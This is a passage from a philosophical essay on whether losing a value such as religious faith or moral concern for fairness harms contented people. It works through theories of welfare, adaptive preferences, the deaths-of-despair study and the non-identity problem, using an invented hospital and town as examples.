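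Even if these examples refute the experience requirement, they don't show that the doctor is worse off. The businessman wanted real love and would be horrified to learn the truth, whereas the doctor no longer wants what she lost and might read her diaries with mild amusement.

Nagel imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and whose remaining desires are all satisfied by a custodian. The man doesn't mind his condition, but most people would think he had suffered a terrible misfortune. Nagel argues that a person's good or bad fortune depends on his history and possibilities, so we have to consider the man he was and the man he could have been now.

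The doctor also has a history, and could still have been a believer. But the injured man lost nearly all his abilities, while she can still reason, work and love her family. Someone could pity him for that loss without pitying her for a change of values. Nagel also doubted that every unrealised possibility is a misfortune. He wrote that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for us if all human beings were naturally blind. So his argument applies more easily to the doctor than to successors who never had her faith. Their case raises the separate problem of comparing different people.

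### Asking people about the experience machine

Nozick's experience machine example depends on people refusing the machine because they value reality, but they might refuse just because they prefer the life they already have. Weijers (2011), in *Intuitive biases in judgments about thought experiments*, argues that this preference, known as status quo bias, best explains their refusal.

Felipe De Brigard tested the idea by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now leave it for their real lives. If people cared mainly about reality, most should have left, but about half chose to stay. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to be plugged into a machine. This suggests that some of the resistance is to the machine itself.

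Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger. In his scenario, Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and has to choose whether to spend the rest in the machine or in reality. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5 percent of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine. Only 16 percent of another 79 people said they would enter the machine in Nozick's original version.

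The surveys weaken Nozick's argument more than his conclusion. Weijers's survey had 82 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, so its result is compatible with a majority either way. Someone who picks the machine for Boris may still think that reality matters, but less than a large gain in pleasure. The experience requirement, by contrast, implies that reality matters to Boris's welfare only through its effect on his experiences.

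Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in the machine. Because nobody has to choose between them, attachment to the familiar should affect the judgment less. If the real life still seems even slightly better for the person who lives it, something besides experience affects how good a life is for that person. Lin concludes that the thought experiment gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively refute it.

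Status quo bias could also distort judgements about the hospital. A reader who believes in God may overrate the doctor's loss because he imagines losing his own faith, while a reader who grew up without religion may underrate it because the doctor now lacks faith, as the reader already does.

### The hospital under different theories of welfare

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The doctor has as much pleasure as she would have had otherwise, so on this view she has lost nothing. A hedonist would still ask whether, when her husband dies, she will suffer more because she has no one to pray to.

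According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This explains the businessman's misfortune, since he wanted his wife to love him and she didn't. The doctor's case depends on whether a desire still counts once she has stopped having it. If only present desires count, and she gets what she now wants, she is no worse off.

A desire theorist could count past desires that were partly about what the person would go on wanting. The doctor may have had such a desire, if she prayed never to lose her faith. Counting every past desire would be absurd, since a man of fifty is not worse off for not having become the train driver he once wanted to be. As a boy, he probably wanted to drive trains only for as long as the idea appealed to him.

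The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He then imagined a pill that would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime by taking the pill than by refusing it. If welfare is the total amount of satisfied desire, the pill is good for him, even if the thought of taking it appals him.

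John Rawls objected that anyone who reasoned like this would be a "bare person", ready to drop any loyalty for greater satisfaction. Some philosophers avoid this result by holding that it matters whether people's existing desires are satisfied, but that creating new desires that are easy to satisfy has no value. The pill would then be bad for Arneson because it frustrates his love for Sam, and his new pleasure in television could not make up for this. But good teachers also create new desires. A girl who learns to love music seems better off for it, although the music satisfies no desire she had before.

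One might also doubt that the person who enjoys the television is still Arneson. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, cites studies in which people imagined meeting an acquaintance again after forty years. Changes in his moral traits, more than any other changes, led them to judge him a different person. If such changes literally make someone a different person, the pill does nothing for the man who takes it. But "he's a different person" may just mean that someone has changed a great deal. Sam would probably still recognise her husband and want him back.

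At the start of her career, the doctor would have refused a pill that removed her faith. Twenty years of small changes have since removed it, without her ever thinking about whether God exists. Slow change isn't always suspect. If she had thought hard about the question and decided that God doesn't exist, she would have used her own judgement, which Arneson's pill bypasses.

Objective-list theorists think some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Their lists typically include knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue. If understanding what a frightened family needs is good in itself, the doctor has lost something by no longer understanding it.

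Faith is harder to put on the list. If God exists, the doctor no longer believes the most important truth there is. If God doesn't exist, she has lost a false belief, which someone who puts knowledge on the list should count as a gain. An atheist could still regret that she lost something that came with her faith, such as the attention to other people that Murdoch thought prayer taught.

Defenders of a list also have to explain why these items belong on it and others do not. They can appeal to intuitions about cases like the businessman's, or argue that certain abilities are central to human nature. Critics reply that nothing can be good for a person if it has no appeal to her at all, and that a list may reflect little more than the tastes of the philosophers who wrote it.

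Hybrid theories are meant to answer this criticism. Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be to have things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. Neither pleasure in something worthless nor a worthwhile thing she doesn't care about would then do much for her. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues instead that there are at least two basic goods, one that can benefit a person only while she feels pleasure and another that can benefit her even when she feels none.

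The table compares the doctor with a colleague who served on the same committee but always thought the hearings were pointless. Both now enjoy life and get what they want as much as they would have if the committee had survived.

| Theory | Doctor who used to care | Colleague who never cared |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | No loss |
| Desire theory, present desires only | No loss | No loss |
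| Desire theory, some past desires count | Loss | No loss |
| Objective list | Loss, if what she gave up is on the list | Loss, on the same condition |
| Hybrid | Loss, if what she gave up was worth caring about | No loss |

"Loss" here means that she is worse off in one respect. On most of these theories, she could make up for it with enough gains elsewhere, for example by spending time with her children on the evenings when the committee used to meet. Anyone who thinks the colleague has also lost something needs a list of goods and has to defend what is on it.

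### Whether losing morality is bad for the person who loses it

When people lose a moral value, the most obvious harm is to others. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that injustice also harms the unjust person. Glaucon asks him to show that a just man whom everyone despises and mistreats is better off than an unjust man whom everyone admires. Socrates answers that injustice is a disorder of the soul, as illness is a disorder of the body. A hedonist would find this unconvincing if the unjust man is untroubled by his injustice.

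Lin's method can also be applied to two nurses who treat patients equally well and enjoy their lives equally. One cares about fairness, while the other follows the protocol and would follow an unfair one just as cheerfully. Many people would say the first nurse has the better life, but they may mean only that she is a better person, which doesn't imply that she is better off. An objective-list theorist who includes virtue on the list has to claim that being good is also good for the nurse, and the example alone can't establish that.

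The claim is more plausible when the loss is broad. Someone who no longer cares about anybody for their own sake cannot have real friends, and most people would count that as a misfortune for her even if she doesn't mind. The hospital staff's loss is much narrower, since they no longer see the bed list as a moral matter but still love their children and keep their promises. Any harm from their loss would fall mainly on the patients.

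### Losses of meaning that nothing replaces

A person's life might also lose meaning without becoming less pleasant. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) considers this possibility for people who lose their jobs to AI. A common answer is that they can find meaning elsewhere. John Danaher, for example, argues that people can achieve excellence, contribute to society and belong to a community through hobbies and voluntary work, and that these are often better than a job.

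Scripter accepts that many other sources of meaning exist but denies that they cancel the loss. He thinks an activity gives a person's life meaning partly through her history and her society. A chaplain who has sat with dying patients for thirty years has built her identity and friendships around the work. If the hospital let her go, she could join a choir, and singing might be as worthwhile as her old work, but it would not continue the life she had made. Scripter warns that AI could destroy existing sources of meaning quickly and for many people at once, and he calls such losses "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes".

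This could be true even of someone who adapts well. The chaplain might come to love the choir and rarely think about the hospital, just as a widow can be happy in a second marriage without having her first husband back. Either life may contain as much meaning as before, though one source of it is permanently lost.

Scripter's argument is about a period of transition, when work is disappearing but many people have built their lives around it, so it offers little support for the claim that later generations have lost something. If an activity matters to people because of their own history with it, it doesn't matter in that way to a nurse who has never met a chaplain. Anyone who says that her life has less meaning than it could have had needs a view of what makes activities meaningful that doesn't depend on her history.

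### A felt harm with an unseen cause

A loss can also cause suffering that people feel but don't trace back to it. Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023), in *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion*, looked for such a connection between religious decline and deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease. Among white Americans aged 45 to 64, the rate of these deaths fell during the 1980s and began rising in the early 1990s. By 1996 it was 38.5 per 100,000, about 17 percent above the earlier trend. The rise began before OxyContin, a powerful painkiller that contributed to many later deaths, came on the market in 1996.

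Churchgoing began to fall a few years before deaths began to rise. It fell most sharply among middle-aged white people without a college degree, the group that accounted for much of the rise in deaths. Deaths also tended to rise more in states where attendance fell further. Giles and colleagues note that researchers had studied both trends but had largely overlooked how close together they began.

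Two trends can coincide by accident, so the team looked for something that reduced churchgoing for reasons unrelated to people's health. Many states once had "blue laws" banning most work and trade on Sundays. In 1961 the US Supreme Court set out a test that courts could use to strike down such laws, and many states lost or repealed theirs over the following decades. Once shops could open, people had other things to do on Sunday mornings besides going to church.

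Across 24 states, the team compared changes in those that repealed their laws with changes over the same years in those that had repealed them earlier or never had any. After repeal, the share of people attending services weekly fell by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Among people aged 45 to 64, deaths of despair rose by about 2 per 100,000 a year, or 4 percent. The evidence was strongest for suicide.

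Giles and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise in deaths in the early 1990s the decline in churchgoing could explain. Weekly attendance among middle-aged white people without a degree fell by 10 points between 1986 and 1992, about as much as it fell among middle-aged people after a repeal. The rise in deaths was about 5 per 100,000 by 1995, so if this drop in attendance also caused 2 extra deaths per 100,000, it would account for 40 percent of the rise.

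This figure is very rough. Many people left church in the late 1980s because they disliked the politics of the religious right, and they may have fared differently from people who left to shop. The estimate of 2 deaths also depends on adjusting for existing trends in each state. Some estimates without that adjustment range from about 5 to 7.5, which would explain the entire rise or more. The fall in weekly attendance among the middle-aged, taken alone, was not statistically significant.

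Sunday trading might also have caused deaths in other ways, for example by making alcohol easier to buy. The Economist's *Power of the pew* says this may explain part of the increase but points out that suicides rose the most. Giles and colleagues reply that separate laws usually governed alcohol, and they cite earlier research in which heavy drinking increased after repeal only among people who had been religious. But they did not know the religion of those who died, so they could not check whether the extra deaths were among people who had stopped going to church.

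Lehman, in *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?*, accepts that the decline in religion probably contributed to these deaths but thinks the supply of drugs mattered more. He also doubts that the study is about faith itself, because churchgoing brings people together, and a union or a bowling league might protect them just as well. The data fit this reading, since the share of Americans who prayed every day hardly changed while attendance fell. After the study appeared in a journal in November 2025, Oostrom told SciTechDaily that so far nothing has replaced what religion gave many people.

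If the study is right, people can be harmed by a loss whose effects they don't recognise. A man who gave up church in 1988 knew he had stopped going, but when he became lonely and started drinking a few years later, he may have blamed his job or his marriage. His misery counts as a harm even if we accept the experience requirement. A hedonist would point to his pain, a desire theorist to his unmet wish for company, and an objective-list theorist to the friends he lost. They could all agree that he was worse off without agreeing on whether his faith was worth having for its own sake.

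## Whether contentment after the loss counts as evidence

The doctor who drifted away from her faith is happy, and would say so if asked. But people tend to get used to whatever they have, so she might feel the same if she had lost a great deal, and her happiness may not be good evidence that she has lost nothing important. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences, which people form because of what is available, so that they come to want only what they can have.

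### The fox and the grapes

In the fable told by Aesop and La Fontaine, a hungry fox cannot reach the grapes on a high vine and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it gives people what they want. If somebody fenced off the vine, such a utilitarian would count no loss to the fox, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for the fence.

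Elster accepts some ways of learning to live with less. A footballer who takes up chess after injuring his knee knows which option has closed and chooses what to care about instead. Elster calls this character planning. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes without his awareness, "behind the back" of the fox, as Elster puts it. Preferences that change this way also tend to change more than necessary, as when a woman who fails one choir audition decides that all singing is a waste of time.

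Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that a preference is suspect when it results from covert influence, meaning that its true explanation is one the person is necessarily unaware of. He points out that an unconscious origin alone isn't enough, since people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he knew that he did so only because they hung too high, whereas someone who learns what causes hunger still wants to eat. Covert influence undermines people's autonomy, Colburn argues, because they have not decided on the preference for themselves.

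### People who expect little

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have adapted to poverty. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little and complain less, and did not conclude that they were healthier. Philosophers often cite such adaptation as a reason not to equate well-being with happiness, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

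The widowers may have complained too readily, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which group was sicker. A medical examination could show this without relying on how people felt about their health, but no similar examination can show whether the doctor needs God.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years with an abusive husband. Vasanti seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad, but part of women's lot. At the time, she did not have the idea that her husband was violating her rights. Nussbaum concludes that a preference for putting up with abuse should not carry the same weight in public policy as a preference for defending one's own body.

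Vasanti lacked a moral idea, but she was not content. Her pain was evidence that something was wrong, whatever she believed about her rights. The doctor's case is harder because she feels no such pain.

Nussbaum's solution is to judge a society by whether people have certain central capabilities, such as bodily health, practical reason and friendship, even if they don't ask for them. Like objective-list theories, hers depends on what is on the list. But Nussbaum lists things people should be able to do, and leaves them free not to do them. People who are fasting and people who are starving both go hungry, but only those fasting could eat. Freedom of religion is on her list, so a society has not failed a woman who could worship but prefers to stay at home.

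### When to distrust a preference

Elster and Colburn judge a preference by how it arose. Other philosophers ask whether the person would endorse it if she were better informed, or whether what she prefers is bad for her.

Serene Khader looks mainly at the harm. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argued that treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy picks out the wrong preferences, and that identifying the right ones requires a theory of what is good. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, her later book sets three criteria for an adaptive preference: it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she might give it up if she examined it and her conditions improved. The person may hold the preference consciously, and Khader avoids saying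 that the conditions caused it.

Khader deliberately leaves "basic flourishing" vague so that outsiders will work out the details with the people they hope to help, because outsiders easily misjudge them. Outsiders may mistake making the best of a bad situation for a real preference. A cashier who works every Sunday, for example, may still wish she could go to church. Outsiders may also overlook a forced trade-off. Khader describes a woman who risks HIV infection because she depends on her husband for income and safety and dares not anger him. A nurse who says nothing about an unfair ranking may likewise care about fairness but need her job. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a deprived one.

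The reviewer asks why a reasonable choice made under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference when the fault lies in the conditions. This criticism is fair, and it suggests that many apparent losses of value are really losses of opportunity. If the nurse spoke up at the first meeting after the hospital brought back its committee, she had never stopped caring.

Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences. People come to love the food they grew up with and the careers that happen to be open to them, and it would be strange to call them irrational for it. Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects. He doesn't require her to know everything about the alternatives, since hardly anyone could.

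### Defending what contented people say

Harriet Baber defends the view that people are well off when they get what they prefer against Nussbaum's cases. In a 2007 paper, she argued that women like Vasanti do not prefer their lives to better ones. They would choose something better if they knew about it and could have it, and they are badly off because they can't. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), Baber responds to Khader's worry that such a view obliges society to satisfy "deformed" preferences, which Baber thinks rests on a misunderstanding of what a preference is. A wife can rank a life without violence above her own while seeing no way to get it, so her resignation does not reveal what she prefers.

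Baber adds that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are usually better off if they can satisfy it. On Baber's view, we should judge whether the doctor is worse off by asking how the doctor would rank a life with her old faith against her present life. If she knew what both were like and still preferred her present life, there would be no reason to discount her contentment.

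Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to the use of the idea of adaptive preference against disabled people. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others put this down to adaptation. But that explanation is needed only if disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. A sceptic could still reply that someone may rightly value being disabled without knowing whether she would have been better off otherwise. The same exchange can take place about religion. A priest who says that unbelievers are content only because they have adapted is assuming that they lack something.

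The philosopher Jessica Begon distinguishes two criticisms that people often confuse. Calling a preference adaptive may mean that it is a bad guide to the person's interests, or only that it is a bad guide to what society owes her. A wheelchair user who is happy at home is still entitled to a ramp at the town hall, and saying so does not imply that she is wrong about her own interests. Similarly, families in the invented hospital might be entitled to a hearing even if most of them would rather not have one.

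A preference can also be good for a person now even if it would have been better for her never to acquire it. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, considers experiences that transform a person, so that different things are good for her afterwards. The doctor may now get more from a quiet Sunday at home than she would from church. But twenty years ago, a change that deepened her faith might have done her more good than the one that ended it. Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be true on the most widely defended theories of well-being.

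If Terlazzo is right, the doctor's contentment is fairly good evidence that she should not try to recover her faith, but much weaker evidence that losing it did her no harm. The question also arises for her children, who never had the faith, because someone had to choose how to bring them up. Either upbringing would have given them preferences that suited it, so we cannot tell from their later satisfaction which was better.

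### When the option is still open

Elster's argument assumes that an option has closed. He suggests that if a person is free either to do something or not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her wish. A church in the doctor's street holds a service every Sunday. She is free to attend, so on this view she is not like the fox.

The order of events also matters. The fox stops wanting the grapes after failing to reach them, but churches often close because people have already stopped coming. When American states repealed their Sunday trading laws, people gained options, and some used their new freedom to stay away from church, which is nearly the opposite of sour grapes. In the invented hospital too, the staff hated the committee's meetings before the software arrived. Elster's diagnosis would fit much better if they had loved the meetings and begun to call them pointless only after management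 abolished them.

But a church can be open to people who can't seriously consider believing what it teaches. In 1896 the American philosopher William James distinguished live options from dead ones. He told his audience that belief in the Mahdi, a redeemer awaited by many Muslims, was not a real possibility for them, though it would be for an Arab. The creed of the parish church may likewise not be a real possibility for a man who grew up without religion.

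This reply can prove too much. If an option counts as closed simply because someone can't take it seriously, every firm opinion becomes an adaptive preference, including a believer's rejection of atheism. Something other than the person's own attitude has to close the option, such as having nobody left to teach the practice or too few people to take part. A lone Crow warrior could not have kept counting coups, however much he wanted to.

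Nussbaum distinguishes a person's developed abilities, which she calls internal capabilities, from the outside conditions needed to use them. A literate woman in a country that bans books has the ability but not the conditions. A man who walks into a church having lost, or never learned, the concepts of sin and grace has the reverse problem. He may do whatever the congregation does, but he can't yet do it as worship. The church example is not Nussbaum's. The man could presumably learn the concepts, so worship is partly open to him.

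Moral questions can close in the same way. Any nurse in the hospital is free to wonder who deserves the bed, but her answer changes nothing because the software has already chosen. If she stops wondering because it is useless and then comes to think the question was always silly, she is like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

### Contentment by design

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) shows what adaptation would look like if a government planned it. In its World State, technicians grow people in bottles for particular jobs. They train lower-caste babies with electric shocks to avoid books and flowers, and play slogans to sleeping children. Adults take a drug, soma, whenever they feel low. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, explains that people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." He keeps a Bible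 locked in his safe and thinks God probably exists, but the citizens feel no need for religion.

Most readers feel that these people have lost something, and Elster's approach supports that view, since somebody deliberately closed off books and religion and trained children not to want them. The test of endorsement misses the loss, because citizens who reflected on their lives would approve of them by standards that came from the same training. Colburn's test may miss it too, because the citizens know in general terms that conditioning made them what they are, and they are glad of it.

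Under a test of harm, it is easy to condemn the stunting of lower-caste embryos, but harder to condemn the life of Lenina Crowne, a healthy and cheerful young woman with plenty of friends. To call her life bad, a critic has to argue that truth or lasting love is worth more than comfort. The novel's critic is John, who grew up outside the World State with a volume of Shakespeare and claims the right to be unhappy. But his upbringing formed him just as hers did, and he eventually kills himself, so his example does not prove that the other way of life is better.

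Unlike the loss in *Brave New World*, the hospital's loss was unplanned. The managers wanted quicker decisions and didn't care whether the staff kept thinking about fairness. Mond also has to hand out soma and exile people who think for themselves to keep his society content. Contentment that needs so much maintenance is weaker evidence that the loss was harmless than contentment that lasts on its own.

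### The monk and his descendant

Mond tells John that people believe in God because others conditioned them to. His point is cynical, but it raises a difficulty for anyone who would explain away unbelievers' contentment as a product of their upbringing, since upbringing also shaped believers.

Suppose a widower with a grown son enters a monastery in 1400. His parents taught him to pray before he could walk, and he has never met an unbeliever. He is at peace there until he dies. Six centuries later, his descendant works as an accountant in the same town. The accountant's parents never mentioned God, he has never prayed, and he is as content as the monk was. The table applies the tests to both men. A man fails a test if it gives reason to distrust his contentment or, in the case of Nussbaum's list, if he lacks something he should have.

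| Test | Monk | Descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Closed option (Elster) | Probably fails, since unbelief was never open to him | Passes, if faith is a real possibility for him |
| Covert influence (Colburn) | Passes, unless he believes only because he can't face his wife's death | Passes, unless he disbelieves only because faith would disrupt his life |
| Endorsement on reflection (Bruckner) | Passes | Passes |
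| Basic flourishing (Khader) | Passes, unless fasting ruins his health | Passes |
| Central capabilities (Nussbaum) | Fails, since he was not free to leave the faith | Passes, unless he never learned enough to use his freedom |

The monk does worse. By most of these tests, the theory of adaptive preferences casts at least as much doubt on faith as on its disappearance, so someone who mourns the decline of faith will have trouble using the theory to support their case.

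The monk can partly defend himself. He knowingly gave up property and remarriage when he took his vows, which is character planning of the kind Elster approves of. This defends his way of life but not the belief behind it. He could add that a belief may be true however a person came to hold it, as when a child learns multiplication from her parents. But the descendant can say the same about his unbelief, so how they came to their views does not settle which of them is right.

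Both men pass the test of endorsement only because it is so easy to pass. A stricter version would give each man full information about the other's life. The descendant could read about prayer, but the monk would tell him that he can't understand it without years of practice. Those years might change him so much that his verdict would no longer be that of the man who began. The monk would face the same problem if he tried living without God. Most people who have lived both ways left one life for the other, so it is no surprise that they approve of the life they chose.

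Whether the two men pass the flourishing test depends on what flourishing includes. Both pass under Khader's minimal version. The descendant would fail if flourishing included friendship with God, and the monk would fail if it included freedom from superstition. With either addition, the result would just reflect what the person applying the test already thought about religion.

People do use these arguments against believers. Velji's *The Philosophy of Piety* discusses attempts in Canada to stop veiled Muslim women from taking the citizenship oath and holding public service jobs. Part of the justification was that these women could not have chosen the veil autonomously, given their patriarchal upbringing. Anyone who rejects that argument should hesitate before telling contented secular people that they don't know what they are missing.

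### How much weight contentment can bear

Contentment is weak evidence because people would often be content whether or not they had lost something. Suppose we start with a 50 percent estimate that the doctor has lost something important. Suppose also that 95 percent of people who have lost nothing are content, and that 90 percent of people who have lost something are content too, because they adapted. Learning that she is content should then lower our estimate to about 49 percent. If adaptation were rarer, and only 30 percent of people who had lost something were content, the estimate would fall to 24 percent.

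These figures are invented, and nobody knows how readily people adapt to losing a value. But as long as people who have lost nothing are at least as likely to be content as people who have lost a value, her contentment isn't evidence of a loss. A critic may say that it is compatible with a loss, but he can't treat it as a symptom of one, as Heidegger came close to doing when he said that his age no longer noticed God's absence. The monk's contentment is equally weak evidence about his own life, since he might have been just as peaceful if his faith had done him no good.

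Unhappiness would be more informative than contentment. If 90 in 100 people adapt, learning that the doctor was unhappy would raise the estimate from 50 to 67 percent, though she might be unhappy for some other reason.

A better test is to restore the option and see whether people take it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe restricted religion for decades, then fell. According to Pew surveys, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox rose from 37 percent in 1991 to 71 percent in 2015, although few attended church weekly. Over roughly the same period, the share of Czechs who called themselves Catholic fell from 44 to 21 percent. Some Russians may have been waiting to return to a faith the state had denied them, while others were probably embracing a national identity. The Czechs' lack of interest outlasted the restrictions, which makes it harder to dismiss as sour grapes. But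 many Czechs had grown up without learning what a Catholic does in church, so lifting the restrictions may not have given them much of a choice.

A critic who concludes that the Czechs or the doctor lost something needs support that doesn't depend on how content they are. He might find that people without a congregation are lonelier when they fall ill, or that staff who no longer discuss fairness overlook unfair rankings. Without such findings, he would have to argue that faith or moral reflection is worth having for its own sake, and a contented person may reasonably ask to hear that argument before agreeing that anything is missing.

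## Who is harmed, and by whose standard

Even if a critic persuaded contented people that prayer, or arguing about fairness, is worth doing for its own sake, he would still have to say whom its disappearance harmed. The people who did it may have continued until they died, and the people who don't do it now may never have done it, in which case no individual lost it.

### A formula for harm

On the comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if her lifetime welfare is lower than it would have been had the event not happened. The size of the harm is the difference between the two levels of welfare.

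Suppose a town gives up churchgoing entirely through cohort replacement, and that the main benefit of church was company in old age, which nearly every theory of welfare would count as a good. A grandfather worships among friends until he dies, with a lifetime welfare of 75 on some scale. He would also have had 75 without the change, so it doesn't harm him. His granddaughter is a baby when her parents stop going. She ends up lonelier than she would have been, with 70 instead of 75, so on this account the change harms her by 5, even though she never held the value that was lost.

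A different version of the account compares a person's welfare with what it was before the event. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that this version is more plausible than its reputation suggests, though she combines it with the idea that being badly off is also a harm. On its own, this version would not count the granddaughter as harmed, because she was never better off than she is now. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives a similar counterexample. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is no worse off than before, but she has obviously harmed him.

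The formula has difficulty with another case from the same paper, in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the attack, so the formula implies that it didn't harm him. A hospital manager whose software treats patients unfairly could similarly defend himself by saying that the health ministry would otherwise have imposed something worse. The paper proposes instead that an event harms someone if it adversely affects her welfare. This gives the right answer about Batman, but it doesn't explain what counts as adversely affecting someone, which is hard to determine when a value disappears over several generations.

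### People who would never have been born

The granddaughter's children are a harder case. If the town had kept its churches, she might have met a man at choir practice and had children with him. Instead she met her husband at a gym, so her children exist only because the town changed.

Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that who gets born depends on which egg meets which sperm, so even a small change in when a couple conceives would very probably produce a different child. Parfit doubted that many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. A change in how people spend their Sundays would have a similar effect. After a few generations, the town without churches would probably contain nobody who would have lived in the town with them.

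Suppose 1,000 descendants eventually live there at a welfare of 70. If the churches had survived, 1,000 different people would have lived there at 75.

| | Grandfather | Granddaughter | Later descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare with the change | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Welfare without the change | 75 | 75 | Would not exist |
| Harm on the comparative account | 0 | 5 | None |

Without the change, none of the descendants would have existed, so none of them would have been better off. The 1,000 people who would have had 75 have no complaint either, because they were never born. On the comparative account, no one after the granddaughter's generation is harmed, yet the outcome seems worse than it could have been.

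Parfit's own example was a community with a policy of using up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then the quality of life is much lower for a long time. The people living then owe their existence to the policy, so it is not worse for any of them.

Some philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. David Boonin thinks we condemn them only because low welfare is normally a sign that somebody has been made worse off, and we forget that these cases are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who keep the difference in mind still think it wrong to use up the resources. Boonin's answer is easier to accept in the town's case, because its descendants live well and a fall from 75 to 70 is less alarming than centuries of hardship.

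### Harm without a comparison

One way to count descendants as victims is to define harm without comparing their lives to how they would otherwise have gone. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2014) describes an approach on which an act can harm the people it brings into existence, even if their lives are well worth living. Some supporters rely on the causal account, on which an event harms a person simply by putting them in a bad state.

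Harman (2004), in *Can we harm and benefit in creating?*, considers a policy of permitting radioactive waste. The policy is convenient now but pollutes the world of future people who would not exist without it. Harman counts pain, disease, disability and early death as bad states because they fall short of a normal healthy human life. On this view, people who get cancer from the waste are victims of the policy.

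Seana Shiffrin supports a similar view with the example of a rich man who flies over an island and drops gold bars, each worth millions, as gifts for people he cannot reach any other way. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad on the whole that it happened, but the man has still harmed him. Shiffrin suggests that harm involves a serious conflict between a person's will and her life or circumstances, as when pain or a broken arm forces an unwanted condition on her.

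These accounts apply well to radiation but less well to lost values. Loneliness might count as a bad state, but a lack of prayer does not make anyone unhealthy. On Shiffrin's view, the more fully people have adapted to a loss, the less it harms them, because their will no longer conflicts with how they live. A critic would have to go back to the objective list to call a lack of faith a bad state in itself.

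Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, asks whether an account that explains the harm of a risky energy policy also implies that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving him when they could easily have conceived a different child without the disability. In the energy case, radiation strikes people who already exist, whereas the child has his condition from the start. Most of the town's descendants are more like the child, because they grow up in a place that no longer has the value and nothing happens to them that takes it away.

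### What a tradition can lose

A congregation can exist for centuries while its members come and go. It would have existed with or without the town's change, so the formula applies to it, although it failed for the descendants. If the congregation now has six members and a leaking roof, but would have had 200 members and a choir without the change, it seems worse off.

It isn't obvious that a congregation has any welfare of its own. When people say that something was bad for the church, they may mean only that it was bad for the members or made the church's aims harder to achieve. A group's loss can also benefit everyone else, as when a criminal gang loses its recruits. So even if a tradition can be harmed, we would still have to ask whether it was any good.

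It can also be unclear whether a tradition has ended or changed. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, writing about immigration, points out that cultures survive by changing, so keeping one as it is could not preserve it. If the town's former churchgoers now visit the sick through a secular charity, part of their tradition may survive in that work.

The dead may also be victims. The grandfather may have wanted his church to outlive him. Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves seeing reasons to sustain it, so many people who value a tradition hope it will continue after they die. If a person's welfare depends on whether her wishes come true, even after her death, the change did harm the grandfather, and his zero in the table is wrong. Anyone who accepts the experience requirement will reject this conclusion. Even if the town frustrated his wish, it may have been right to do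 so, as it might be if he had also wanted his granddaughter to obey her husband.

A generation might also act wrongly by failing to pass on what it received. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, treat humanity itself as a set of ideals that people inherit, share and sustain. They quote Abraham Lincoln and an ancient Athenian oath on the duty to hand an inheritance on. Using a legal analogy they admit is imperfect, they argue that a generation that benefits from its ancestors' work and passes nothing on enriches itself at the expense of its successors.

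This duty doesn't require anyone to be worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the non-identity problem is less of an obstacle. But it covers only things worth passing on. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that ideals are not worth preserving just because many people endorse them, and cite the history of slavery as a warning.

### Losses to nobody in particular

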